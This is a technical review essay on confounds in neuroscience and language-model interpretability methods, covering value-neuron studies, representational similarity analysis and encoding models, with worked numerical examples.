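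They therefore added three tests. One replaced the animal's behaviour with that of a simulated learner fitted to the same animal. The other two kept the mixture of slow and fast fluctuations in each neuron's activity but scrambled their timing. In all three, more neurons than expected by chance followed action values in every region except the dorsolateral striatum. The original permutation test found fewer such neurons, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

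Shin and colleagues ran all four tests on simulated neurons and found a false positive rate of about 5% for each. In those simulations, however, each trial kept 80% of the previous trial's deviation from the average, so only about 11% remained after ten trials. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were worried about slower drift, over tens of trials, and blocks lasted around 40 trials. The permutation test's results are more convincing because that test doesn't depend on a model of how neurons drift.

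The reply is less decisive about policy. Depending on the region, only 6–25% of the rats' action-value neurons followed both the sum and the difference of the two action values. Others followed only the sum or only the difference, as neurons for the overall value of the situation or for policy would. Shin and colleagues conclude that action-value signals are mixed with signals for other decision variables. They found a similar mixture in monkeys, in a task that avoided the problem of slow change by varying the values at random between trials. The evidence supports widespread value-related activity, but not a distinct population of neurons devoted to value.

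### A map of the whole mouse brain

Most of these studies recorded from a few regions at a time. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) analysed electrode recordings from 242 regions and images of the cortex's surface. It also used behavioural data from 139 mice, all of which performed the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. In each block of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appeared on the right either 80% or 20% of the time.

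On some trials the pattern was invisible, so the mice could beat chance only by using this prior probability. They were right on 58.7% of these trials, compared with 61.1% for a simulated mouse that matched its guesses to the best possible estimate of the prior.

Findling and colleagues used linear regression to decode that estimate from neural activity just before each pattern appeared. Because both the prior and the recordings change slowly, they compared each result with the same decoder's results on priors from simulated sequences of trials. In one session, the activity of 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex explained 35% of the variance in the prior. Subtracting the typical result for the simulated priors left 28%.

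By this test, 73 of the 242 regions (30.2%) encoded the prior. The researchers didn't correct this figure for the number of regions tested, so about 12 regions would pass by chance. When they combined the electrode recordings with the imaging data and applied a strict correction, 58 regions (24.0%) remained. These included the primary visual cortex, the structure that relays signals to it from the eyes, frontal regions, and parts of the brain that control movement.

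The prior is a probability that something will appear on one side, not a value. But when the pattern is invisible, the prior also determines how likely each turn of the wheel is to earn a reward. A region that encodes the prior could therefore be mistaken for one that tracks the action values of left and right turns, and vice versa.

The number of regions on the map also depends on the amount of data. Findling and colleagues estimate that a region needs about ten recordings to reach significance at the levels they observed, but the median region had six. Some regions may therefore be blank only because they had too few recordings. The imaging data showed the prior in every part of the cortex they analysed, although some of that signal may have come from nerve fibres that originate elsewhere.

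### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for value in the sense used in reinforcement learning. Their reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a partly written response is therefore the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there:

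V(s) = P(correct final answer | s)

This is closer to confidence than to preference. Given a choice, a model may avoid a problem it is almost certain to solve, or prefer one it will probably get wrong. This experiment does not measure what the model would choose.

The value probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts V at each token. Xu and colleagues trained it with temporal difference learning, which penalises two kinds of error:

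δ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) between one token and the next

δ = r − V(s_T) at the end of the response

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor so close to 1 that it hardly matters. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the probe predicts a 60% chance of success at one token and 90% at the next, the difference of 0.3 counts as an error. The final prediction has to match the outcome, and earlier predictions have to be consistent with later ones.

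The researchers looked for the neurons (here, coordinates of the residual stream) that the probe relied on most. For each input, they added up the absolute values of its weights to the probe's hidden layer, then removed the inputs with the smallest totals. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, they measured how well the pruned probe predicted whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC stayed roughly constant as they removed more inputs. They conclude that fewer than 1% of the coordinates are enough for this prediction, though the strongest pruning setting they list kept exactly 1%.

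The predictions were only moderately good. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for a linear probe that used every coordinate. In the smallest model, question length did better than value neurons on both benchmarks. The results for value neurons also come from whichever degree of pruning worked best, an advantage the baselines didn't have.

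The "dopamine neurons" are named after a well-known theory of learning, summarised in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026). Brief changes in the activity of dopamine neurons are thought to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted, and this difference is used to update the animal's estimates of value. To look for a counterpart, Xu and colleagues had a model finish its answer several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct answers as an estimate of value. A second probe predicted how much this estimate had changed since the previous paragraph.

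They kept only paragraphs that changed the estimate by more than 0.3, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes still averaged just 0.28 across layers. With a threshold of 0.1, it fell to 0.15. The probe was still useful for choosing among four possible continuations at each step. Average accuracy on maths problems was 72.3% with the probe, against 67.3% for the best alternative.

### Removing the value neurons

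Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unaltered model answered 75.2% of the MATH500 benchmark problems correctly. The table shows its accuracy after they removed the same proportion of coordinates, chosen in different ways. The "next-token neurons" came from a probe trained on next-token prediction, and Wanda is an existing method for choosing which parts of a network to prune.

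| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

Removing value neurons did much more damage than any of the controls. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues also removed components that other researchers had identified as unusually large or influential, and the most damaging of these removals reduced accuracy only to 65.8%.

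The results show that the model needs these coordinates to solve maths problems, but not that it needs them because they carry an estimate of success. A model that lost only this estimate might become overconfident or stop checking its work, but it is less clear why it would get almost every problem wrong. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage, which removing very few neurons can cause. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of "keystone" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal makes the model collapse, although these are units inside the attention and MLP blocks, not coordinates of the residual stream.

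Xu and colleagues have some evidence that removing value neurons doesn't just damage the model in general. Removing those in layer 2 lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. However, they don't report this comparison for layer 5, where the damage was greatest. General damage could also affect factual recall less because factual answers tend to be much shorter than worked solutions. If removing the neurons gave each token a 0.2% chance of derailing the response, about 55% of 400-token solutions would fail, but only 1% of five-token answers.

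They also report that removing 20% of the value neurons in earlier layers disrupted the activity of a dopamine neuron in layer 5, while removing random neurons did not. They interpret this as a sign that value and dopamine neurons form a single system. But if removing 1% of the value neurons ruins the model's reasoning, removing 20% could disrupt many later signals unrelated to reward.

Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as causal evidence in the abstract, but when discussing the results they call them preliminary and name two unresolved problems. The selected neurons might change if they trained the probe on different responses, and these neurons might overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent replication that helped them understand the results, but do not report its outcome.

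### Which of the brain's problems carry over

Slow drift doesn't affect the main value probe, because each question provides one prediction and one outcome, and the model starts afresh with the next. But drift could make dopamine neurons appear to track value when they don't, because activations and the chance of success can both change gradually over a long response. Xu and colleagues illustrate these neurons with plots of single responses, where a few coincidences can look like a real pattern. They could adapt the permutation test to check whether a neuron's activity fits the changes in value in its own response better than those in other responses of similar length.

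Correlated variables are a more serious concern. A question's length, topic and familiarity all affect how likely the model is to answer it correctly, so a coordinate that tracks any of them will predict success. Xu and colleagues chose temporal difference learning partly to make the probe less dependent on such features. But the main test reads the probe at the end of the question, when these features are the only information available.

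At the last token of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but some of this could still be due to easy questions. A better test would compare attempts at the same question, since the model chooses its words partly at random and will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If a neuron encodes the chance of success, it should distinguish promising partial solutions from unpromising ones.

The pruning result is also weaker evidence of a distinct "subsystem" than it appears. A few coordinates are enough to make the prediction, but the others may contain the same information. In the mouse study, for example, researchers could have decoded the prior from the orbitofrontal cortex alone, although dozens of other regions also encoded it. Repeating the test with a random 1% of coordinates would show whether the selected ones predict any better.

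The selected coordinates do overlap between related models. About 44% of the top 1% were the same in the original Qwen model and in versions trained further with reinforcement learning, far more than chance would produce. Xu and colleagues take this as support for value-related representations that exist before reinforcement learning. However, coordinates with unusually large activations might persist through training in the same way, so the overlap might reflect activation size rather than value.

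The monkey experiments suggest a gentler intervention than setting neurons to zero. Ballesta and colleagues separated the comparison of values from the values themselves with a weak current that disrupted one and left the other intact. In a language model, researchers could raise or lower the activity of the value neurons slightly, without affecting accuracy, and see whether the model's reported confidence changes or it checks its work more or less often. Either change would strengthen the evidence that the model uses this activity as an estimate of its chance of success.

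## Confounds in representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids one problem in the search for value neurons because it doesn't require identifying individual units. It compares the distances between a layer's activations for different prompts. Those distances reflect everything that differs between the prompts, so a layer can match a hypothesis about goals without encoding the goals.

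### From activations to a score

The researcher starts with one activation vector per prompt, all from the same layer and token, and chooses a distance measure. A common choice is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two vectors. Unlike Euclidean distance, this measure ignores differences in overall size. The distances between all pairs of n prompts fill the dissimilarity matrix, which has n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries, or 4,950 for 100 prompts.

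A model matrix is the usual name for the matrix that expresses the hypothesis. The simplest one for goals has a 0 for each pair of prompts with the same goal and a 1 for every other pair. The RSA score is usually the rank correlation between the model matrix's entries and the measured distances, so it depends on the order of the distances but not their sizes. Computing the score at every layer gives a depth profile of goal similarity.

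Researchers judge the score against a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any hypothesis could reach given the noise in the data. In brain studies, they usually estimate it from how well different people's matrices agree. A score of 0.3 is poor if the ceiling is 0.9 but nearly perfect if the ceiling is 0.32. A language model produces practically the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, so a useful ceiling would have to come from reworded prompts or separately trained copies of the model.

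The 4,950 entries are not independent, because each prompt contributes to 99 of them. Schütt and colleagues' *Statistical inference on representational geometries* therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole stimuli and people instead of individual pairs. Resampling this way helps show whether a result would hold for new stimuli of the same kind, but not which property of the stimuli produced it.

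### A layer that encodes only format

Suppose a layer encodes only whether a prompt looks like a chat message or a benchmark question. The distance between two prompts is 0 if they share a format and 1 if they don't. To test whether the layer encodes goals, a researcher uses four prompts, two with goal A and two with goal B.

In the first version of the experiment, goal A always appears in chat format and goal B always in benchmark format. Two of the six pairs share both goal and format, and the other four differ in both. The goal matrix and the layer's matrix are therefore identical, with a correlation of 1.0.

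In the second version, the researcher crosses goals and formats, so that each goal appears once in each format.

| Pair of prompts | Goal matrix | Layer's distance (format) |
|---|---|---|
| A chat, A benchmark | 0 | 1 |
| A chat, B chat | 1 | 0 |
| A chat, B benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| A benchmark, B chat | 1 | 1 |
| A benchmark, B benchmark | 1 | 0 |
| B chat, B benchmark | 0 | 1 |

Each column has four ones, so its mean is 4/6 and its variance is 4/6 − (4/6)² = 2/9. Both columns have a one in two of the six rows, so their covariance is 2/6 − (4/6)² = −1/9. The correlation is

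r = (−1/9) / (2/9) = −0.5

A rank correlation gives the same result, because each column contains only two different values.

The researcher can also fit both hypotheses at once:

layer's distance = b₀ + b₁ · goal + b₂ · format

Only the weights b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1 reproduce all six distances exactly, so regression correctly gives goal a weight of zero. Regression cannot separate goal from format in the first version of the experiment, because the goal and format columns are identical there and any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well.

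The score of −0.5 comes from the design of the experiment, not from the layer pushing prompts with the same goal apart. With only one prompt per combination of goal and format, every pair with the same goal must differ in format. With 25 prompts per combination, the score would be about −0.01. In the four-prompt experiment, a layer that encoded goal and format equally strongly would score +0.5 on the goal matrix, so the meaning of a zero score also depends on the design.

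Unless goals and formats are crossed, so that each goal appears in each format, the measured similarity between goals at each layer is really similarity between formats. Devbunova used crossed prompts to reveal the same error in a probe for evaluation awareness.

### The mimic effect

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that confounds less obvious than format can make very different systems look alike. They started with a network trained to sort photographs into ten categories and measured the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single coloured pixel to every photograph, with a position for each category chosen so that categories far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image.

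A second network, trained on these altered photographs, learned to use only the pixel. It classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and did no better than chance without it. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as that between two normally trained networks. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect. When they placed the pixels so that the distances between them did not match those in the first network, the score fell sharply.

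They repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did.

In these experiments, the researchers fitted the pixels' positions to the matrix they wanted to match, and such a match may rarely occur by chance in practice. So in another experiment they placed the pixels by hand according to a hierarchy of categories, with animate things in one part of the image, inanimate things in another, and faces closer to each other than to bodies. The resulting network matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did. Many properties of natural images, such as colour and texture, could follow the same hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that such confounds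 explain any published result.

Goals often form hierarchies too. Writing code and fixing code are similar goals, and both differ from comforting a user. But prompts about code also share vocabulary, so a matrix of similarities between topics would look much like a matrix of similarities between goals. The problem is worse with just two goals, because any property that separates the two groups of prompts gives exactly the same matrix as the goals.

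The similarity score between two systems can also change when only the stimuli change, which Dujmović and colleagues call the modulation effect. Changing the prompts could therefore change which layer scores highest, as it did with probes for evaluation awareness.

### Similarity that comes from the input

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, studied a confound that mainly affects shallow layers. Images that resemble each other pixel by pixel tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network. As an extreme case, they made two copies of an image network and added so much random noise to the weights that neither copy could be expected to do anything useful. The first layers of these copies had a similarity of 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA, compared with 0.95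 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on related images.

Cui and colleagues corrected for this by computing a similarity matrix K⁰ from the raw input and subtracting the part of the layer's matrix K that it predicts:

K′ = K − αK⁰

where regression determines α. The score for the random networks fell to 0.43, while the related networks kept a score of 0.72. The correction was less useful in deeper layers. In the last four of the network's eight blocks, neither the original nor the corrected measures could reliably tell related networks from random ones.

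In a language model, the effect depends on which tokens' activations the researcher compares. If the prompts for one goal share words such as "top left", activations averaged over all tokens may show goal similarity even before the first layer. Activations at a marker that ends every prompt would show no goal similarity at that point.

### Task order and noise

In brain imaging, RSA can find structure in pure noise. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) analysed scans of the orbitofrontal cortex from a task with 16 states, some of which often followed certain others. The states formed three groups in the brain data, as they did in the task, which would fit the theory that this region represents the states of a task. But replacing the scans with random numbers and running the same analysis produced a similarity matrix that explained 84% of the variance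 in the entries of the matrix from the real scans.

The cause is the slowness of the signal. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which peaks about six seconds after neurons fire and takes more than twelve seconds to settle, so the responses to neighbouring events overlap. Researchers separate them with a regression. If X describes the expected time course of each state's response and β the true activity patterns, the estimate is

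β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

where ε is noise. The second term mixes the same noise into the estimates for different states. With only two states whose expected time courses correlate at 0.6, uncorrelated noise alone gives their estimated patterns a correlation of −0.6. States that often follow each other therefore end up with related patterns whatever the brain is doing.

Skipping the regression doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues analyzed scans of people at rest as if they had been doing the task, comparing the raw activity at the times when each state would have occurred. The order of the states and the slow drift of the noise still explained about half of the variance in the resulting matrix.

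This matters for any comparison between a model's layers and brain scans. Activations from separate prompts don't overlap in this way, but activations from a single long session may overlap in a similar way. Suppose an agent pursues goal A for 20 steps and then goal B for 20. Neighbouring steps share most of their recent context, so their activations will tend to be alike even if the model encodes neither goal. The resulting profile across layers would probably rise where attention brings in that context. Running each goal in a separate session, or switching goals in an irregular order, would reduce the problem.

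### The same information with a different matrix

The confounds so far produce high scores without the right content. Scores can also be low when the right content is present, because two equally good codes can have different dissimilarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates this with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most to its preferred direction and is silent for the half of the circle facing away from it.

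If four neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each of these directions activates exactly one neuron. The patterns for north and east share no active neurons, so their similarity is 0. If all four preferred directions rotate by 45 degrees, north and east each activate two neurons and share one of them, which raises their similarity to 0.5. A downstream decoder could recover any direction perfectly in both cases. In general, if the preferred directions rotate by an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity of neighbouring compass directions is sin φ · cos φ.

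The difference between the lowest and highest similarity shrinks quickly as the number of neurons n grows. When n is a multiple of four, it is

(2/n) · tan(π/n)

which is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.1 for eight. A layer with thousands of units might therefore seem safe. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that training can make many neurons line up with one another until they act like four, and that a penalty on activity can silence all but four. The preferred directions also kept drifting as training continued, and the matrix drifted with them.

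Suppose a model's goals are to move north, east, south or west, and the goal matrix treats opposite directions as farther apart than neighbouring ones. With a little noise in the activations, a layer with the first arrangement would score about zero and a layer with the second nearly 1. The profile would rise steeply between the two layers even though they carry the same information about the goal. Nobody has shown that language models encode goals with so few units, so this example illustrates how the scores could be misinterpreted but doesn't estimate how large the error would be.

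### Features that take up unequal room

Low scores may more often arise because networks devote very different amounts of their activity to features they use equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses what the results mean for neuroscience, reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

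The hard feature was at least as important to the output as the other feature, despite its small share. Adding or subtracting a vector for either feature flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a much smaller vector. A goal could therefore be easy to steer even if RSA barely detects it.

RSA scores between networks reflected the easy features. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features from the same digits. This last result also undermines the noise ceiling. If researchers had set the ceiling by comparing the hard-feature networks with each other, the easy-feature networks would have exceeded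 it without being able to do the hard tasks.

Suppose a layer encodes goal and format along separate directions, format accounts for ten times as much variance, and nothing else varies. In a large crossed set of prompts, the ordinary correlation between the goal matrix and the squared distances is about 0.10. If the variance from format shrinks in later layers until it equals the variance from the goal, and the encoding of the goal stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.71. A researcher reading this depth profile might conclude that the later layers represent the goal more strongly, although only format changed. Rank correlation is less affected, at about 0.45 in the earlier layer, but only if other differences between prompts are too small to change the order of the distances.

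The feature that explains the most variance can differ between parts of a trained transformer. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to classify strings of nested brackets. Nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input, but the type of the first bracket explained the most just before the output. Features that a network learned later also tended to explain less variance. If this carries over to large models, a goal learned in the last stage of training might explain little of the variance in activity even if it strongly affects behaviour.

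### The same score with a different organisation

RSA can also miss a change in the network altogether. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a critique presented at an ICML workshop, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Half of the networks had an extra training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. In the other half, most neurons responded to several digits to different degrees.

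Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. Their average RSA scores against the ordinary networks were 0.961 for the specialised networks and 0.958 for the ordinary ones, a difference easily explained by chance. But a measure of how the neurons were organised fell from 0.958 in the ordinary networks to 0.502 in the specialised ones. The specialised networks also relied on more separate pathways for each digit and were slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images (28% against 32%).

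RSA ignores this kind of difference by design. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argue that ignoring the tuning of individual neurons helps researchers see what information a population makes available to downstream neurons. Bertram and colleagues accept that similarity scores are informative about this, and object only to treating a high score as evidence that two systems work the same way. The small loss of accuracy on blurred images suggests that the difference in organisation had a limited effect on behaviour, at least in this task.

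The omission is more serious when the question is where a model's goals are. One layer might spread information about the goal over all its units, while another concentrates it in a small specialised group. The two layers could score the same on a depth profile, although only the second would contain anything like a goal module. Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5% of neurons from the mouse retina or visual cortex was enough to get close to the maximum score, so little can be inferred from a high score about what most of the units do.

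### Defences and their limits

None of these critics recommends giving up RSA. Dujmović and colleagues consider it useful for comparing data with matrices derived from clearly stated hypotheses, but they criticize its use for comparing two complex systems. A goal matrix is derived from a clear hypothesis, so their criticism applies less to a depth profile of goal similarity. Such a profile still needs a good design, as the four-prompt example shows.

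The most direct protection is to cross the goal with the likely confounds. *Dorsolateral prefrontal activity supports a cognitive space organization of cognitive control*, a brain-imaging study, had to separate the type of conflict in a task from the location of the stimulus. Because the two varied together within each person, the researchers varied the locations between people. They then built a matrix with 1,400 rows (35 participants × 20 conditions × 2 runs) and left out every entry that compared a person with themselves.

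Crossing is limited because researchers can cross only the confounds they think of. Dujmović and colleagues consider this a severe problem for photographs, which vary in countless ways. Text prompts are easier to control, especially in artificial tasks such as the grid world, where the researcher generates every token.

Cross-validated distances deal with noise. An ordinary distance can't be negative, so noise makes even two identical patterns look some distance apart. To avoid this, researchers measure each pattern twice and multiply the differences:

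d = (x₁ − y₁) · (x₂ − y₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are independent measurements of one pattern and y₁ and y₂ of the other. If the true patterns are the same, the noise in the two differences is unrelated and the average result is zero. For a language model, the two measurements could come from two sets of rewordings, so that only differences that survive a change of wording would count. A confound that appears in both sets, such as a benchmark template, would survive too.

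Cai and colleagues tested a related remedy, comparing patterns from separate scanning runs, and found that it removes the spurious structure but underestimates how similar the patterns are. Their own method, Bayesian RSA, estimates the similarity matrix directly from the raw scans. It reduces the bias considerably, but some remains when the signal is very weak.

Adding competing model matrices extends the regression from the four-prompt example. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used this approach to compare small language models with the brains of people learning an artificial language. It fitted the matrices from two layers of a model and nuisance variables together to each brain matrix, to estimate what each layer added. A study of goals should include competing matrices for format, topic, the words that prompts share and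 the action the model is about to take.

The upcoming action confounds similarity analysis most in late layers. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained language models on artificial languages and compared their activations with two matrices, one for the meaning of the input and one for the correct output label. Activations generally matched the output label most strongly near the end of the network, while similarity of meaning could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. So if each goal in a set of prompts always leads to the same next word, a late peak in goal similarity may reflect only that word.

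Choosing the best layer out of many requires a correction for chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that researchers who compare two networks often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which means 1,024 comparisons for two 32-layer models. They shuffle the stimuli in one network, find the best match again, and repeat this many times to see how high it gets by chance. With this correction, much of the evidence that larger networks are converging on the same overall geometry disappeared, although agreement about which stimuli are nearest neighbours remained. A researcher could test the peak of a goal profile by shuffling the goal labels in the same way. As with probes, shuffling corrects for chance but not for confounds such as format.

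### Little evidence on goals so far

No published study seems to use RSA to track a language model's goals or values across layers. The closest is *The Value Axis* (2026), which searched Qwen3-8B for a direction that indicates whether the model is on the right track. The direction from layers 21–22 distinguished text before the model met a criterion from text after it, with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to find the direction. Directions from before layer 13 were nearly orthogonal to those from after it, and the study suggests that the representation of value emerges in the middle layers.

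That comparison uses the angle between directions. RSA ignores rotations, so if the activations only rotated after layer 13, a depth profile of value similarity would stay flat. If the profile rose at the same point, the activations would have changed by more than a rotation. Running both analyses on the same activations would help distinguish a change of format from the appearance of something new.

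A first RSA study of goals could use the grid world. The researcher would place the agent so that each goal square sometimes requires a move left and sometimes a move right, and would vary the wording of the instructions independently of the goal and the move. A regression at each layer could then include matrices for the goal, the agent's position, the next move and the wording. If the weight for the goal rose in the middle layers, then fell in later layers as the weight for the next move rose, this would support what probe results suggest, that a network gradually turns its goal into an action.

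## Confounds in encoding models

Similarity analysis reduces a layer to distances between prompts, whereas an encoding model predicts the activity of each unit separately. Correlated variables confound both methods, but encoding models also have problems of their own. Neuroscientists have debated these problems mostly in studies that use language models to predict brain activity.

### The regression and its score

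Let y be the activity of one unit, or of one voxel (a small cube of tissue in a brain scan), across n stimuli. X is a table with one row per stimulus and one column per feature. An encoding model predicts y as Xb, where b contains one weight per feature. If there are more features than stimuli, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly and predict new data badly. Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large weights. It chooses the b that minimises

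‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

and the solution is

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then score the predictions ŷ on data they kept out of the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the training data. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Many brain studies report the correlation between ŷ and y instead.

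As in similarity analysis, researchers compare the score with a noise ceiling. If only 20% of the variance in a voxel's activity recurs when people hear the same sentence again, no description of the sentence can explain more than 20%, and an encoding model with an R² of 0.10 explains half of the explainable variance. For a language model's activations, the ceiling is close to 100%, so if task variables explain 40% of a layer's variance, the other 60% comes from something the researcher left out or described in the wrong form.

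Some encoding models predict brain activity (y) from a layer's activations (X). These models compare layers with a brain, so they provide no evidence about goals unless the experiment varies the goal. Other encoding models predict one coordinate of a layer's activation vector (y) from task variables such as goal, format and topic (X). These provide direct evidence about where a goal is.

### Unique and shared variance

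Suppose that goal, format and topic together explain 40% of the variance at layer 15 of a model. Format and topic without the goal explain 37%, and the goal alone explains 25%. Variance partitioning divides up the total by subtraction:

- unique to the goal: 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03
- shared: 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22
- unique to format and topic: 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15

The shared part arises because certain goals tend to come in certain formats, and the regression can't tell which of the two produced it.

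The table extends the example to three layers. In this invented model, each layer encodes goal and format along separate directions, topic has no effect, and goal and format correlate at 0.74 across the prompts.

| Layer | All variables | Without goal | Goal alone | Unique to goal | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
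| 25 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The depth profile for the goal alone peaks at layer 15, while the profile for its unique variance peaks at layer 25. The goal's own direction accounts for 0%, 7% and 13% of the variance at layers 5, 15 and 25, so the unique profile peaks at the right layer but is too low there. At layer 5, the goal seems to explain 11% of the activity, although that layer encodes only format. If the researcher crossed goals with formats, both profiles would be 0%, 7% and 13%.

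A goal with a small unique share may still be important. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature can account for little of the variance and still strongly affect a network's output.

The penalty in ridge regression can also shift weight from the goal to the format. Suppose the best prediction puts a weight of 1 on a single goal column, which adds a penalty of λ. If 100 identical columns described the format, a weight of 0.01 on each would have the same total effect but add a penalty of only 0.01λ. Banded ridge regression deals with this by giving each group of features its own λ.

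### Neighbouring data in training and test sets

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 language models predicted brain activity in three datasets. GPT-2 XL did best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the explainable variance. They took the results as evidence that predicting upcoming words shapes how the brain understands language. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), and Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues did so again in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026).

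The original study had split its data randomly into training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could appear in both. Brain activity is similar at neighbouring moments for reasons that have little to do with the words, as with the slow drift that produced false value neurons. A regression can therefore score well using only information about which passage a test sentence comes from.

To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built features that contained no linguistic information. Each sentence's features resembled those of nearby sentences in the same passage and had nothing in common with those of other passages. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, in all three datasets. They accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one dataset, over 50% in another and nearly all in the third. When the researchers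 held out whole passages, the features scored zero by design. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

The choice of split also reversed the depth profile. In the dataset where people read short passages, random splits favoured GPT-2 XL's early and late layers, while holding out whole passages favoured the intermediate ones. The correlation between the two profiles ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations of a sentence's tokens.

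The same mistake is easy to make when predicting a layer's activations from a goal. If an agent pursues one goal throughout a session, and steps from that session are in both the training and test sets, the goal's label also identifies the session. The regression can then use the label to predict activations that reflect anything else those steps have in common. Holding out whole sessions prevents this only if several sessions share each goal.

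### Position and length

Untrained language models, whose weights are random, also predicted brain activity surprisingly well in the 2021 study. Some researchers concluded that the transformer design is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the passages dataset. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, so even an untrained copy produces similar activations for sentences at the same point in a passage. Its first MLP block also adds values with a positive average to every token's activations, so when researchers sum the activations over a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length. In the later analysis, position and the number of words accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset.

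For the trained model, the share that a set of simple features M accounts for is

share = 1 − (R²(M and GPT-2 XL) − R²(M)) / R²(GPT-2 XL)

Position, word count and fixed word vectors, which ignore context, accounted for over 85% in the passages dataset. Position and word count alone accounted for over 80% in one of the other two datasets and nearly 100% in the other. For layer 15 in the invented example, the formula gives 1 − 0.03/0.25 = 0.88, so format and topic account for 88% of what the goal explains.

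These percentages don't prove that GPT-2 XL predicts only trivial things. In one dataset, activity in many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as people build up its meaning, so a feature that counts words will also track comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues accept that their data can't separate word count from comprehension. Someone studying goals would have more control, because they could write prompts of equal length for every goal.

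### Good prediction without a shared computation

Antonello and Huth (2024) challenge the inference that a model that predicts brain activity well shares computations with the brain, in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* They used brain scans of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and tested 97 sets of features from language models, translation models and other systems. Features that were better for predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85. But how well a set of features predicted brain activity also correlated with how well it predicted all the other sets (0.86) and the internal activations of an English-to-German translation model (0.78).

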